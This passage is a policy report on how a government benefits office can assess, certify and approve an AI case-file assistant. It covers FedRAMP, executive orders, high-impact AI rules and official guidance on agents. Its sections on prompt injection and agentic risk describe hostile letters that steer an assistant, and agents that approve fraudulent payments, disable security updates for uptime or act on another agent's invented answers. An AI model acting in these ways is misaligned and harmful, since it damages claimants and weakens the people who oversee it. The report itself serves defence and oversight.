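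The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. They may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they help the government choose. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes conditions on this access that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. A developer can therefore release a model without taking part.

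Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

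By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had gone to court (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Security is a reasonable argument for keeping parts of such a process secret. If the test questions leak, developers can train models to answer them, which makes the scores much less informative. If a threshold is published, a developer might keep its measured score just below it. Detailed results could also show hostile governments which models are most useful for attacks, or reveal what NSA knows about breaking into systems.

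A buyer has good reasons to want publication. The benefits office cannot judge whether a test is relevant to its own use without knowing what the test measured, and outside experts cannot correct mistakes in tests they have not seen. Secrecy can also favour large suppliers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right has called for its release.

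The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the security arguments apply mostly to test questions and detailed results. CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark private but publishes the design, the number of attacks, the settings and the main scores. The government could likewise publish the framework's rules and a general account of the method. But even full publication would be of limited use to the benefits office, because the classified tests measure how much a model could help someone attack other systems, while the office needs to know whether a letter can mislead its assistant.

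### Proposals for independent evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, act as outside assessors. The centres' contracts restrict other work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do with cloud services under FedRAMP. The centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, since they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes NSA. They could still catch technical errors, and they already have the secure buildings and specialists the work requires.

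The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a broader plan, in which a federal body would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor that wants a developer to hire it again has a reason to be lenient, and assignment by a neutral body would weaken that incentive. But the scheme would be optional, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out. CAISI runs its own tests, so the paper's claim that safety evidence comes entirely from companies and the assessors they choose is too strong, though it is closer to the truth for the commercial products that agencies buy.

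The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). These evaluators could see failed internal tests and compare the version under test with the one on sale, which outside testers of a hosted model cannot do. They might also become too close to the company, as resident inspectors can in any industry. The draft is not law, so for now an agency that wants this access has to negotiate for it in its own contract.

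## Using certificates for the hosting service

The benefits office can test how its assistant handles a hostile letter, but it cannot inspect the cloud company's computers or watch the people who run them. A certificate lets the office rely on someone else's inspection. How far it can rely on that inspection depends on what the inspectors examined and what the company has changed since.

### Common Criteria and fixed versions

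Common Criteria is an international certification scheme that still covers many firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, although Britain stopped issuing certificates under it in 2019. The developer writes a "security target", which identifies the product's exact version and configuration and lists the security functions it should have. A licensed laboratory studies the design, tests those functions and searches for vulnerabilities. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which other member countries recognise up to an agreed depth of evaluation.

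The certificate applies only to the version the laboratory evaluated. After a minor change, the developer can ask the national body to extend the certificate, but a major change needs a new evaluation. This suits a smart-card chip, which may stay the same for years. The supplier of a hosted model could replace the model, rewrite the system prompt and adjust the filters while the laboratory was still evaluating the first version. Any of these changes would also be hard to classify as minor, because retraining a model to correct one fault can alter its answers to unrelated questions.

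An open-weight model avoids the version problem because the office can keep using the same file. The laboratory would still need a list of functions to test, and the developer can write one for the harness but not for the model. Common Criteria is therefore more useful for the conventional components that the assistant runs on, such as the hardware that stores encryption keys.

### FedRAMP's older route

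Cloud services change constantly, so FedRAMP requires suppliers to keep reporting after the first review. Its older route to authorisation is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls. The supplier writes a system security plan explaining how it meets each applicable control. A private assessor accredited under the programme audits the plan, and an agency authorises the service.

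*Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by an engineer who took products through FedRAMP, says these plans often run from 800 to more than 1,000 pages. Each page describes the service as it was when someone wrote it, and the independent assessment happens only once a year. FedRAMP acknowledges that suppliers usually have to build a separate government version of the product, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. Small companies may not be able to afford that. With AI products, the government version may also run an older model than the one private customers get.

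FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, but existing certificates will stay active until at least the end of 2028, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*.

### Key Security Indicators

The replacement, called 20x, began as a pilot in 2025. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was open to suppliers generally, and the first applications followed in August. Suppliers no longer need an agency sponsor.

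Under 20x, a supplier shows that it achieves a set of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and supplies much of the evidence as machine-readable data. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators under ten themes, including access management, logging, recovery and supply-chain risk. One is that "modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored", and another is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs.

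None of the 46 indicators concerns the behaviour of a model, so a supplier could satisfy all of them even if its assistant obeyed every instruction hidden in a letter. NIST's unfinished control overlays for AI might eventually help fill this gap, because they draw on the same catalogue as the related controls that most of the indicators already list.

For each indicator in the pilot, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) required the supplier to summarize its goals, the resources covered, the automated and manual checks, how often each check ran, and the current status. The goals had to include clear pass and fail criteria, but the supplier wrote them, so two suppliers could report success on the same indicator using quite different tests. An agency comparing them has to read the criteria as well as the results.

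### What automation checks well and badly

Teuscher led several submissions to the first phase of the pilot in 2025, when the indicators consisted of 51 checks. Software collected most of the evidence directly from the cloud systems and displayed it on live dashboards. A machine-readable file replaced the long written plan. One or two full-time engineers handled the process, using AI tools and evidence the company had gathered for earlier audits.

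FedRAMP wanted automated validation for more than 80% of its requirements, but Teuscher reports that some checks remained manual and showed only how things stood on a particular day. The current list of indicators gives a fair idea of which kinds are hard to automate. A program can check every hour whether a database accepts connections from the internet, whether stored files are encrypted, or whether someone has changed a server's settings. It is much less useful for judging whether staff training is effective or whether executives support the company's security goals, both of which are on the list.

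Even a good automated check covers only the resources listed in its inventory. If an engineer copies case files to a server missing from that inventory, the check will still report that everything is in order. A human assessor might find the server by asking an engineer how files get from one place to another.

The first set of indicators also left out the control families for maintenance, physical security and the protection of storage media. The pilot was for products that run on another company's cloud, so the supplier had no buildings of its own to describe. The benefits office would have to rely on the cloud company's certificate for those controls.

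Teuscher concludes that 20x takes less time and money than Rev5 and gives a more current picture. The second claim is convincing for settings that change daily. But Teuscher had worked for a company that sells compliance software, names few weaknesses and gives no figures on whether the new checks found or missed more security flaws. The report is good evidence that a small team can complete the process, but weaker evidence that the process makes services safer. Teuscher also advises suppliers not to assume that a partly met indicator means failure, since the aim is to give agencies an accurate account of risk to act on. A certified service may not fully meet every indicator, so an agency should read the status of each one.

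### Classes A to D

In May 2026 FedRAMP replaced its low, moderate and high labels with four classes. A class indicates how much assurance information the supplier has committed to provide, and FedRAMP warns that it is not a measure of the service's security. A company with excellent security might choose a low class to keep its government prices close to its commercial ones.

| Class | What FedRAMP presumes it is adequate for |
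|---|---|
| A | Pilots, configuration and testing, or uses with extremely low or negligible risk |
| B | Most low-impact agency systems, and some others with additional safeguards |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high-impact ones with additional safeguards |
| D | Most agency systems at any impact level, but not classified ones |

The impact level describes the agency's own system and depends on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do. If the benefits office rates its system as moderate because leaked medical reports would seriously harm claimants, a Class C service would normally come with enough information. A Class A service could be adequate for a trial with invented claimants.

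According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, Class A is for commercial products that already have a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's security measures worked over a period of months. FedRAMP has said it knows of concerns about the quality and reliability of these audits. It responds that Class A should encourage suppliers to obtain a stricter certificate before agencies go beyond negligible- or low-risk pilots. That is reasonable if agencies do limit themselves to such pilots, but people who use a successful pilot tend not to want to give it up.

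### What the agency still has to authorise

FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization" because many people inside and outside government wrongly believed that FedRAMP was accepting the risk on behalf of every agency. Each agency still has to accept the risk itself by issuing an authorisation to operate. According to FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a May preview of the new rules, the agency must then send its authorisation letter to FedRAMP.

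The evidence behind a certificate bears unevenly on the five claims that the benefits office wrote for its case-file assistant.

| Office's claim | What the FedRAMP evidence can contribute | What the office still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff see no files that they could not open directly | How the supplier limits access within its own service | The assistant's account in the office's file store |
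| 2. The assistant cannot change records or send messages to others | How strictly the supplier defines the privileges of its services | The tools and account rights in this installation |
| 3. Text goes only to the named host, which deletes it, and nobody trains on it | Encryption, outside services used, and possibly deletion | The contract and the retention settings |
| 4. Hidden instructions succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts | Nothing | Red-teaming of the complete product |
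| 5. The office can trace each summary for a year | Whether the supplier keeps and reviews tamper-resistant logs | Whether the logs record each request and file, and whether the office can get them |

For the third claim, the office can use the product pages in FedRAMP's public marketplace. Since 2 November 2026, these pages have listed the outside services that a product relies on and shown which of them have FedRAMP certificates, according to FedRAMP's change log (2026). If the assistant sends text to another company's model, that company should appear in the list. One of the indicators covers removing an agency's data on request, including from backups where appropriate. FedRAMP also publishes an optional version of that indicator, so the office should find out which version the supplier had to meet.

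### Priority for AI services

FedRAMP has twice given AI services priority in its queue. Under its 2024 prioritization framework, it planned to judge generative AI products against set benchmarks but then asked for model cards instead, as GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) reported. Model cards are weak evidence, but they are at least about the model. FedRAMP removed the framework's page in January 2025, citing President Trump's order rescinding earlier executive orders.

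The second scheme began on 18 August 2025, after the council of federal chief information officers had urgently requested it. It covered conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) required a service to meet five criteria:

- It offers enterprise features, namely single sign-on, automated account management, access based on staff roles, and real-time analytics.
- It keeps customers' data separate and protected, and nothing a model learns from training on a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
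- At least five major agencies want it, or the council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorisation within two months of acceptance.

The data criterion is useful to an office that handles medical reports, but it covers where information goes after training, and a model could meet it and still be vulnerable to deceptive inputs. The other four criteria cover administration, demand, purchasing and speed. None of the criteria requires red-teaming, an attack success rate or even the previous year's model card.

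This was not necessarily a mistake, because FedRAMP reviews hosting and agencies needed some way to decide which applications it should handle first. But a buyer who sees "prioritised" beside an AI product's name may take it to mean that someone has tested the AI.

The criteria now have little practical effect. They direct suppliers to the submission requirements of the first 20x pilot, which ended in September 2025, and FedRAMP has since marked that pilot's indicators as outdated. Any supplier can now apply for 20x without a sponsor, which removes the main advantage of priority. FedRAMP's change log records no withdrawal of the scheme up to 16 November 2026, so the scheme seems to have lapsed without a formal end.

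The first case also took longer than the two-month target. FedRAMP put ChatGPT on the priority list on 2 September 2025, and its marketplace dates the certificate to 9 January 2026, about four months later. A six-week government shutdown fell within that period.

### AI certificates in November 2026

Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, received the first Class C certificate issued fully under the 2026 rules. The FedRAMP marketplace dates its status to 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). The best-known assistants have pilot certificates. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that ChatGPT held a pilot certificate in Class C and Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B. Seven services had Class A certificates, and no service yet had a full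 20x certificate in Class B or D. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic.

A supplier may have received a pilot certificate before it fully met the indicators. FedRAMP gave services authorised in the first pilot phase a year to do so, provided that they made progress each quarter. Suppliers in the second phase had to show "significant progress" before they applied. The marketplace has distinguished pilot certificates from full ones since 21 October, and the benefits office should ask a supplier with a pilot certificate which indicators it still has to meet.

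A certificate may also provide little information about the underlying model, as Perplexity's product shows. The platform uses language models from other companies, FedScoop reported when the service gained priority. FedRAMP examined how Perplexity runs the platform, and Perplexity could start using different models.

It is unclear how many agencies rely on the pilot certificates. According to Will, FedRAMP said in November that the products were already widely used across government but that it lacked the data to show this in the marketplace. An agency therefore cannot treat the marketplace as a reliable record of other agencies' experience.

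### The GCC High case

The best-documented failure of a FedRAMP review concerned Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of services, including email and Teams, for agencies and contractors with highly sensitive information. The review followed the older route and involved no AI. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reconstructed what happened from internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

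The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and soon began using it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the service encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft objected that producing these for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with just email. Months later, they received a paper on encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption happened. Reviewers said that competitors such as Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail.

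By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions. Its interim director ended the review because the diagrams were still missing, and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department both objected.

A new director restarted the work in 2024 with a new team, which managed to examine only two of the many services, email and Teams. The team found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and its summary reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024. The team wrote in the summary that refusal would affect the agencies already using it, and that approval with conditions was better value. A cover report warned agencies about the deficiencies and the unknown risks.

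Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it never received the team's critical findings. Lorimer (2026), the Microsoft executive responsible for Office 365 engineering, replied in *Built on Trust* that the reporting was flawed and the review was "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer also said that follow-up plans for remaining problems are standard practice and that agencies' chief information officers can read the full package. This is true, but a follow-up plan covers problems reviewers have found, and the reviewers' main complaint was that they could not see enough to find problems.

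GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that the programme had since strengthened its oversight, and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Under White House guidance from 2024, FedRAMP was expected to do more, including having expert staff able to validate suppliers' security claims. With GCC High, FedRAMP appears to have fallen short of even the narrower role GSA describes, because the reviewers reported that they had insufficient information.

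The reporting does not show that attackers exploited the undocumented parts of GCC High, but it gives one example of what the security plan left out. Engineers based in China had helped to maintain the service, although Justice Department rules barred foreigners from such work without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that the plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. The company has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

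### Who pays the assessor

Under FedRAMP, the supplier hires and pays the private firm that assesses it. Coalfire and then Kratos worked on the assessment of Microsoft's GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms had privately admitted that getting the information they needed from Microsoft was "difficult to impossible". FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence if they were unwilling to put them in their official reports. An agency reading only the official report would have missed those concerns.

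Kratos says that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective plan, which Kratos disputed. Coalfire did not answer written questions. In an earlier ProPublica investigation, a former Microsoft employee who worked with Kratos on several FedRAMP reviews compared the company's part in them to "leading the witness".

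GSA says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet their professional obligations, and that an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding. FedRAMP can also withdraw a firm's accreditation. These safeguards help only if someone notices a lenient report, and in this case FedRAMP learned of the difficulty through private conversations. Assigning assessors through a neutral body, as the proposed evaluation clearinghouse would do for AI, would address the incentive more directly.

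For checks that a program can run, automated evidence gives the assessor less room to overlook a bad result, but the supplier still chooses which resources the program examines. The benefits office can ask the assessor what it requested and did not receive, and can ask FedRAMP the same question.

### Speed against depth

The case for faster review is strong. When GSA announced priority for AI services, one of its officials said that 20x cut the timeline "from months to a few weeks". FedRAMP reports that it issued 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog. Slow review can also weaken security, because staff who cannot get an approved assistant may paste claimants' letters into an unapproved one. Wider choice also makes it easier to refuse a supplier. FedRAMP approved GCC High largely because agencies already depended on it, and an agency with several certified alternatives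 would be less likely to become so dependent on one product.

Agencies lose scrutiny by people who can recognise a missing answer. By the time of ProPublica's investigation, FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff called it little more than a rubber stamp. The first 20x pilot produced 12 initial authorisations from 26 submissions, so FedRAMP did not pass everything at once, but that ratio does not show how closely anyone examined the submissions. The work that FedRAMP no longer does falls to agencies, which often lack the people to do it.

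This trade-off suits some products better than others. For a recent product built entirely on a modern cloud service, automated checks can cover most of the configuration, and a longer written plan might add little. For a large suite built on decades-old code, someone has to work out where the data goes before a program can check it. That work was never finished in the GCC High review, despite years of paperwork, so the older process doesn't guarantee a thorough review either.

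Low prices can make a hasty decision harder to reverse. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the discounted AI deals that agencies signed in 2025 with the free security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government a few years earlier. An agency that relies on a cheap assistant for its daily work may later find it hard to give up, as the Justice Department did with GCC High.

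The benefits office will probably learn more about its main risk by using the weeks it saves to red-team the assistant than by reviewing the hosting for longer.

### Australia, Germany and the European Union

Australia gives agencies an assessor's report instead of a certificate. The Australian Signals Directorate endorses individual assessors under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). An assessor compares a cloud service with the controls in the government's Information Security Manual and reports the remaining risks, and each agency decides whether to accept them. The directorate itself certified cloud services until 2020. An IRAP report is harder to mistake for government approval than a certificate, although the cloud company usually still pays the assessor.

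Germany's BSI publishes a catalogue of cloud security criteria called C5. An auditor hired by the cloud company issues a Type 1 report on whether the company's security measures were suitably designed on a given date, or a Type 2 report on whether they also worked over a period. Since July 2025, German law has generally required a Type 2 report for cloud services that handle patients' data in the public health insurance system. Most certificates, by contrast, become compulsory only when a buyer demands them.

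The BSI also published the AIC4 criteria for AI cloud services in 2021. They cover resistance to attack, the quality of training data, reliability, explainability and bias, so they are much more relevant to the benefits office's fourth claim than any FedRAMP indicator. But the BSI wrote them before assistants based on large language models were widely used. An auditor can confirm that the supplier tests its model against attacks without checking whether those tests include prompt injection through a scanned letter.

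The European Union relies more on product law. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and the remote processing they need to work. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and the main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A service that staff reach only through a web browser will often fall outside the Act. The EU's version of Common Criteria, EUCC, is voluntary and has applied since February 2025.

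For most products under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer assesses conformity itself and then applies the CE mark. The AI Act likewise lets the supplier of a high-risk system for judging benefit claims assess its own product. The AI Act's duties for these systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. A CE mark makes the supplier legally responsible for its declaration but may not mean that anyone outside the company has examined the assistant. The benefits office should ask who did the assessment and request the technical documentation behind it.

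## Deciding whether to adopt, and on what conditions

The benefits office now has test results, contract terms, a hosting certificate and a list of requirements marked met, not met or not verified. Some risk will remain whatever that evidence shows, and an official has to decide whether the assistant is worth that risk.

### Who signs, and for what

A US agency may need two signatures before it uses an AI system. Under Circular A-130, OMB's general policy on information systems, a senior official signs the authorisation to operate, accepting the security risk of running the system. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or memorandum M-25-21, requires a separate signature for AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. If the system summarises benefit claims, the first official might ask whether someone could steal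 the case files, and the second whether a false summary could cause a claimant to lose a payment.

M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained officials accept AI risk at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably officials who answer for the results of the work. Powell and Oswald preferred to leave this responsibility with senior management. The head of claims processing knows better than any executive what harm a bad summary can do, but also has a backlog to clear and so a reason to be optimistic about the risk. As a partial safeguard, the memorandum requires a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The signing official must see the reviewer's comments, but the memorandum does not prevent the official from signing despite them.

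The official should describe the residual risk precisely enough for a successor to tell whether the judgement was wrong. For example, the official might write that hostile letters distorted fewer than 1% of summaries in October's test, that nobody can confirm that the cloud company deletes text after 30 days, and that testing has not ruled out a hidden trigger. The statement should also give the date the acceptance expires.

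### Approve, limit, pilot or refuse

The office can reasonably approve a product outright when it meets every essential requirement and the remaining risk needs no special conditions. More often, the office can approve the product with limits that remove the worst outcomes. These limits are much stronger when software enforces them. For example, an assistant without an email tool can't email case files, whereas a staff handbook rule against emailing them depends on everyone remembering it.

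A pilot is useful when only real use can answer a question, such as whether busy caseworkers notice false summaries. It needs an end date and a result that would stop it. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from its minimum practices if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. Agencies need some room to experiment, but losing a payment through a mistake harms a claimant just as much in a pilot as in full use.

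The office should refuse a product if it fails an essential requirement, or if the supplier withholds the evidence for one, and no limit on the product's use would make up for it. The office should tell the supplier which finding led to the refusal, so that the supplier knows what to fix.

### High-impact AI in the United States

M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is used in this way. They include medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, decisions about federal employment, and eligibility for government benefits. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer,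 and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices.

If the case-file assistant is high-impact, the office has to apply seven practices.

| Minimum practice | What the benefits office would do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the assistant on realistic files. Without access to the model, query the service and study its answers. |
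| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, effects on claimants, independent review and signature. |
| Continuing monitoring | Have people check periodically for worse performance, security problems and changes in use. |
| Staff training | Teach caseworkers what this assistant tends to get wrong. |
| Human oversight | Keep a person accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable. |
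| Remedies and appeals | Give affected claimants a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. |
| Feedback | Let caseworkers and claimants report problems. |

An agency that does not follow the required practices must safely stop using the AI. Its chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

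Whether the assistant is high-impact depends on how caseworkers use it. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, interpreted "high-impact" narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data and the logic before adopting the AI's work. OPM concluded that most tools for evaluating job applicants are therefore not high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly influence a decision and still be exempt from the safeguards.

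OPM's reasoning holds only if the independent review takes place, with caseworkers opening the original letters and using the assistant as an aid to reading. If they decide from the summary because they have 60 more files to get through, the assistant's output has become a principal basis for the decision, regardless of how the office has classified it. The office could check its logs to see how often staff open the originals.

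Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices or stop using the AI. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs completed compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help to review colonoscopies, and withdrew or retired four more. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Justice and Homeland Security departments had posted no update. Some of the reclassifications may well be justified, since a general office assistant is rarely used to make decisions about people's rights. But an agency can reach full compliance by relabelling its systems, so compliance figures are weak evidence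 of safety.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A benefits office would therefore have to comply even if a caseworker made the final decision. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which puts a system on one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. Requirements for peer review, explanation and human involvement increase with the level, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The directive is mainly about fairness to the person affected, so the benefits office would still need a separate security authorisation.

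### Why the NCSC limits the damage

The NCSC's advice on prompt injection affects what an official can reasonably demand before signing. David C, a technical director at the agency, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, the database attack that programmers learned to prevent by sending commands and data separately.

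That fix has no equivalent in a language model, which predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. Blocking known phrases is particularly weak because an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

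This argument applies to current language models, and a future design might separate instructions from data. Until one does, a clean test result is the wrong condition for approval. The expected loss from attacks depends on how often they succeed and how much damage each one does. Testing cannot put a reliable upper limit on how often attacks succeed, but the office can limit the damage. If the harness lets an agent change no more than 50 records a day, and staff check the changes every evening, a successful attacker can alter at most 50 records before the next check.

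David C advises designers of systems that use tools to assume that an attacker could gain direct access to those tools. A rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A claimant may ask for a change to their own address but cannot approve a payment, so an agent reading the claimant's letter should only be able to submit the request. The office should also log failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

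Permissions are less effective against false information. A read-only assistant can still wrongly report that a claimant has recovered from an illness, and no access setting will prevent that. A caseworker can limit the damage only by checking the original before acting.

### The joint guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most complete government advice on limiting what agents can do. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It groups the dangers into five categories: privilege; design and configuration; behaviour; structure; and accountability.

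The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate privilege risks with a purchasing agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Poor configuration makes such an attack easier, for instance when a system checks permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the old result.

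Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. One told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. When several agents are connected, one can treat another's invented answer as fact. If this leads to a wrong payment, investigators may be unable to work out which agent or design choice caused it.

The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the edition published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, keeps that restriction. But elsewhere the Australian edition recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, then increasing access and autonomy in phases as evaluation results justify it. It also sets out controls for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation used agents only for low-risk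 work. On the stricter reading, the benefits office should not give an agent any access to case files. An office that chooses the looser reading should record that choice as a risk it has accepted.

Identity controls are meant to let the organisation trace each action to an agent. Each agent gets its own cryptographic identity, with keys it does not share. The organisation keeps a registry of approved agents and denies access to any others. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless.

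An agent should have only the access its task requires, and the system should check permission at every request. High-impact actions need credentials issued just before use. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. In the benefits office, the assistant would use its own account, and the harness would check the caseworker's permission with the file store every time it opens a file.

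An AI agent should need a person's approval before it takes any action that is hard to reverse or could do serious harm if it is wrong, such as deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that an attacker has deceived might decide that none do. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask a person.

Having people approve an agent's changes takes staff, however. If an agent proposes 2,000 changes a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the checking takes nearly 17 hours, a full day's work for two people. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts. Rojas would let agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges, continuous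 monitoring and well-separated networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection defended human supervision.

Each position works for a different kind of action. Rojas's conditions suit changes that the office can easily reverse, but monitoring detects a mistaken payment only after the money has gone. An office without enough staff to approve payments should not automate them.

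### A decision table for three uses

The same model could be acceptable for one job and unacceptable for another. The conditions below are illustrative and assume that the hosting certificate suits the data involved.

| | Public-document search | Internal case summaries | Agent that changes records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum evidence** | A check that the search index holds only public documents, and a sample of answers compared with their sources | Evidence for the office's five claims, and a trial that counts how many planted errors caseworkers catch | The same evidence, rewritten for an agent that can change records, plus failed attempts to make forbidden changes and a successful restoration of altered records |
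| **Limits** | No connection to internal systems, and a link to the source in every answer | Read-only access no wider than the user's own, no outside messages, and a check of the original before any decision against a claimant | One reversible type of change at first, a daily cap, a separate identity, and human approval for anything that affects a payment |
| **Finding that should stop adoption** | The tool can reach a non-public file | A user obtains a forbidden file, or staff routinely decide from the summary alone | Text from an outsider can change payment details or another person's record without approval |
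| **Usual outcome** | Approve | Pilot, then approve with limits | Refuse, except for narrow and reversible changes |

Staff searching public documents may type a claimant's name or illness into the search box, so the office should handle the queries as sensitive even though the documents are not.

A sensible first task for an agent that changes records would be marking documents as received, because a mistake might delay a claim but staff can correct it. Changing an address is riskier, though it seems just as routine, because a fraudster could use it to divert a claimant's letters, including the one warning that someone has changed their bank details.

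### GPT-5.6 in government

In the summer of 2026, agencies had to decide whether to adopt a new model in a product that many already used. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI had staggered the release at the US government's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reports that the Trump administration approved the release after weeks in which only a small group of government-vetted partners had access.

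The word "approval" may overstate the review's legal force, since Executive Order 14409 ruled out a mandatory licence. Agencies also had no published framework showing what officials would test or what result would make them object.

*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorisation. Weeks earlier, one of the OpenAI models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack.

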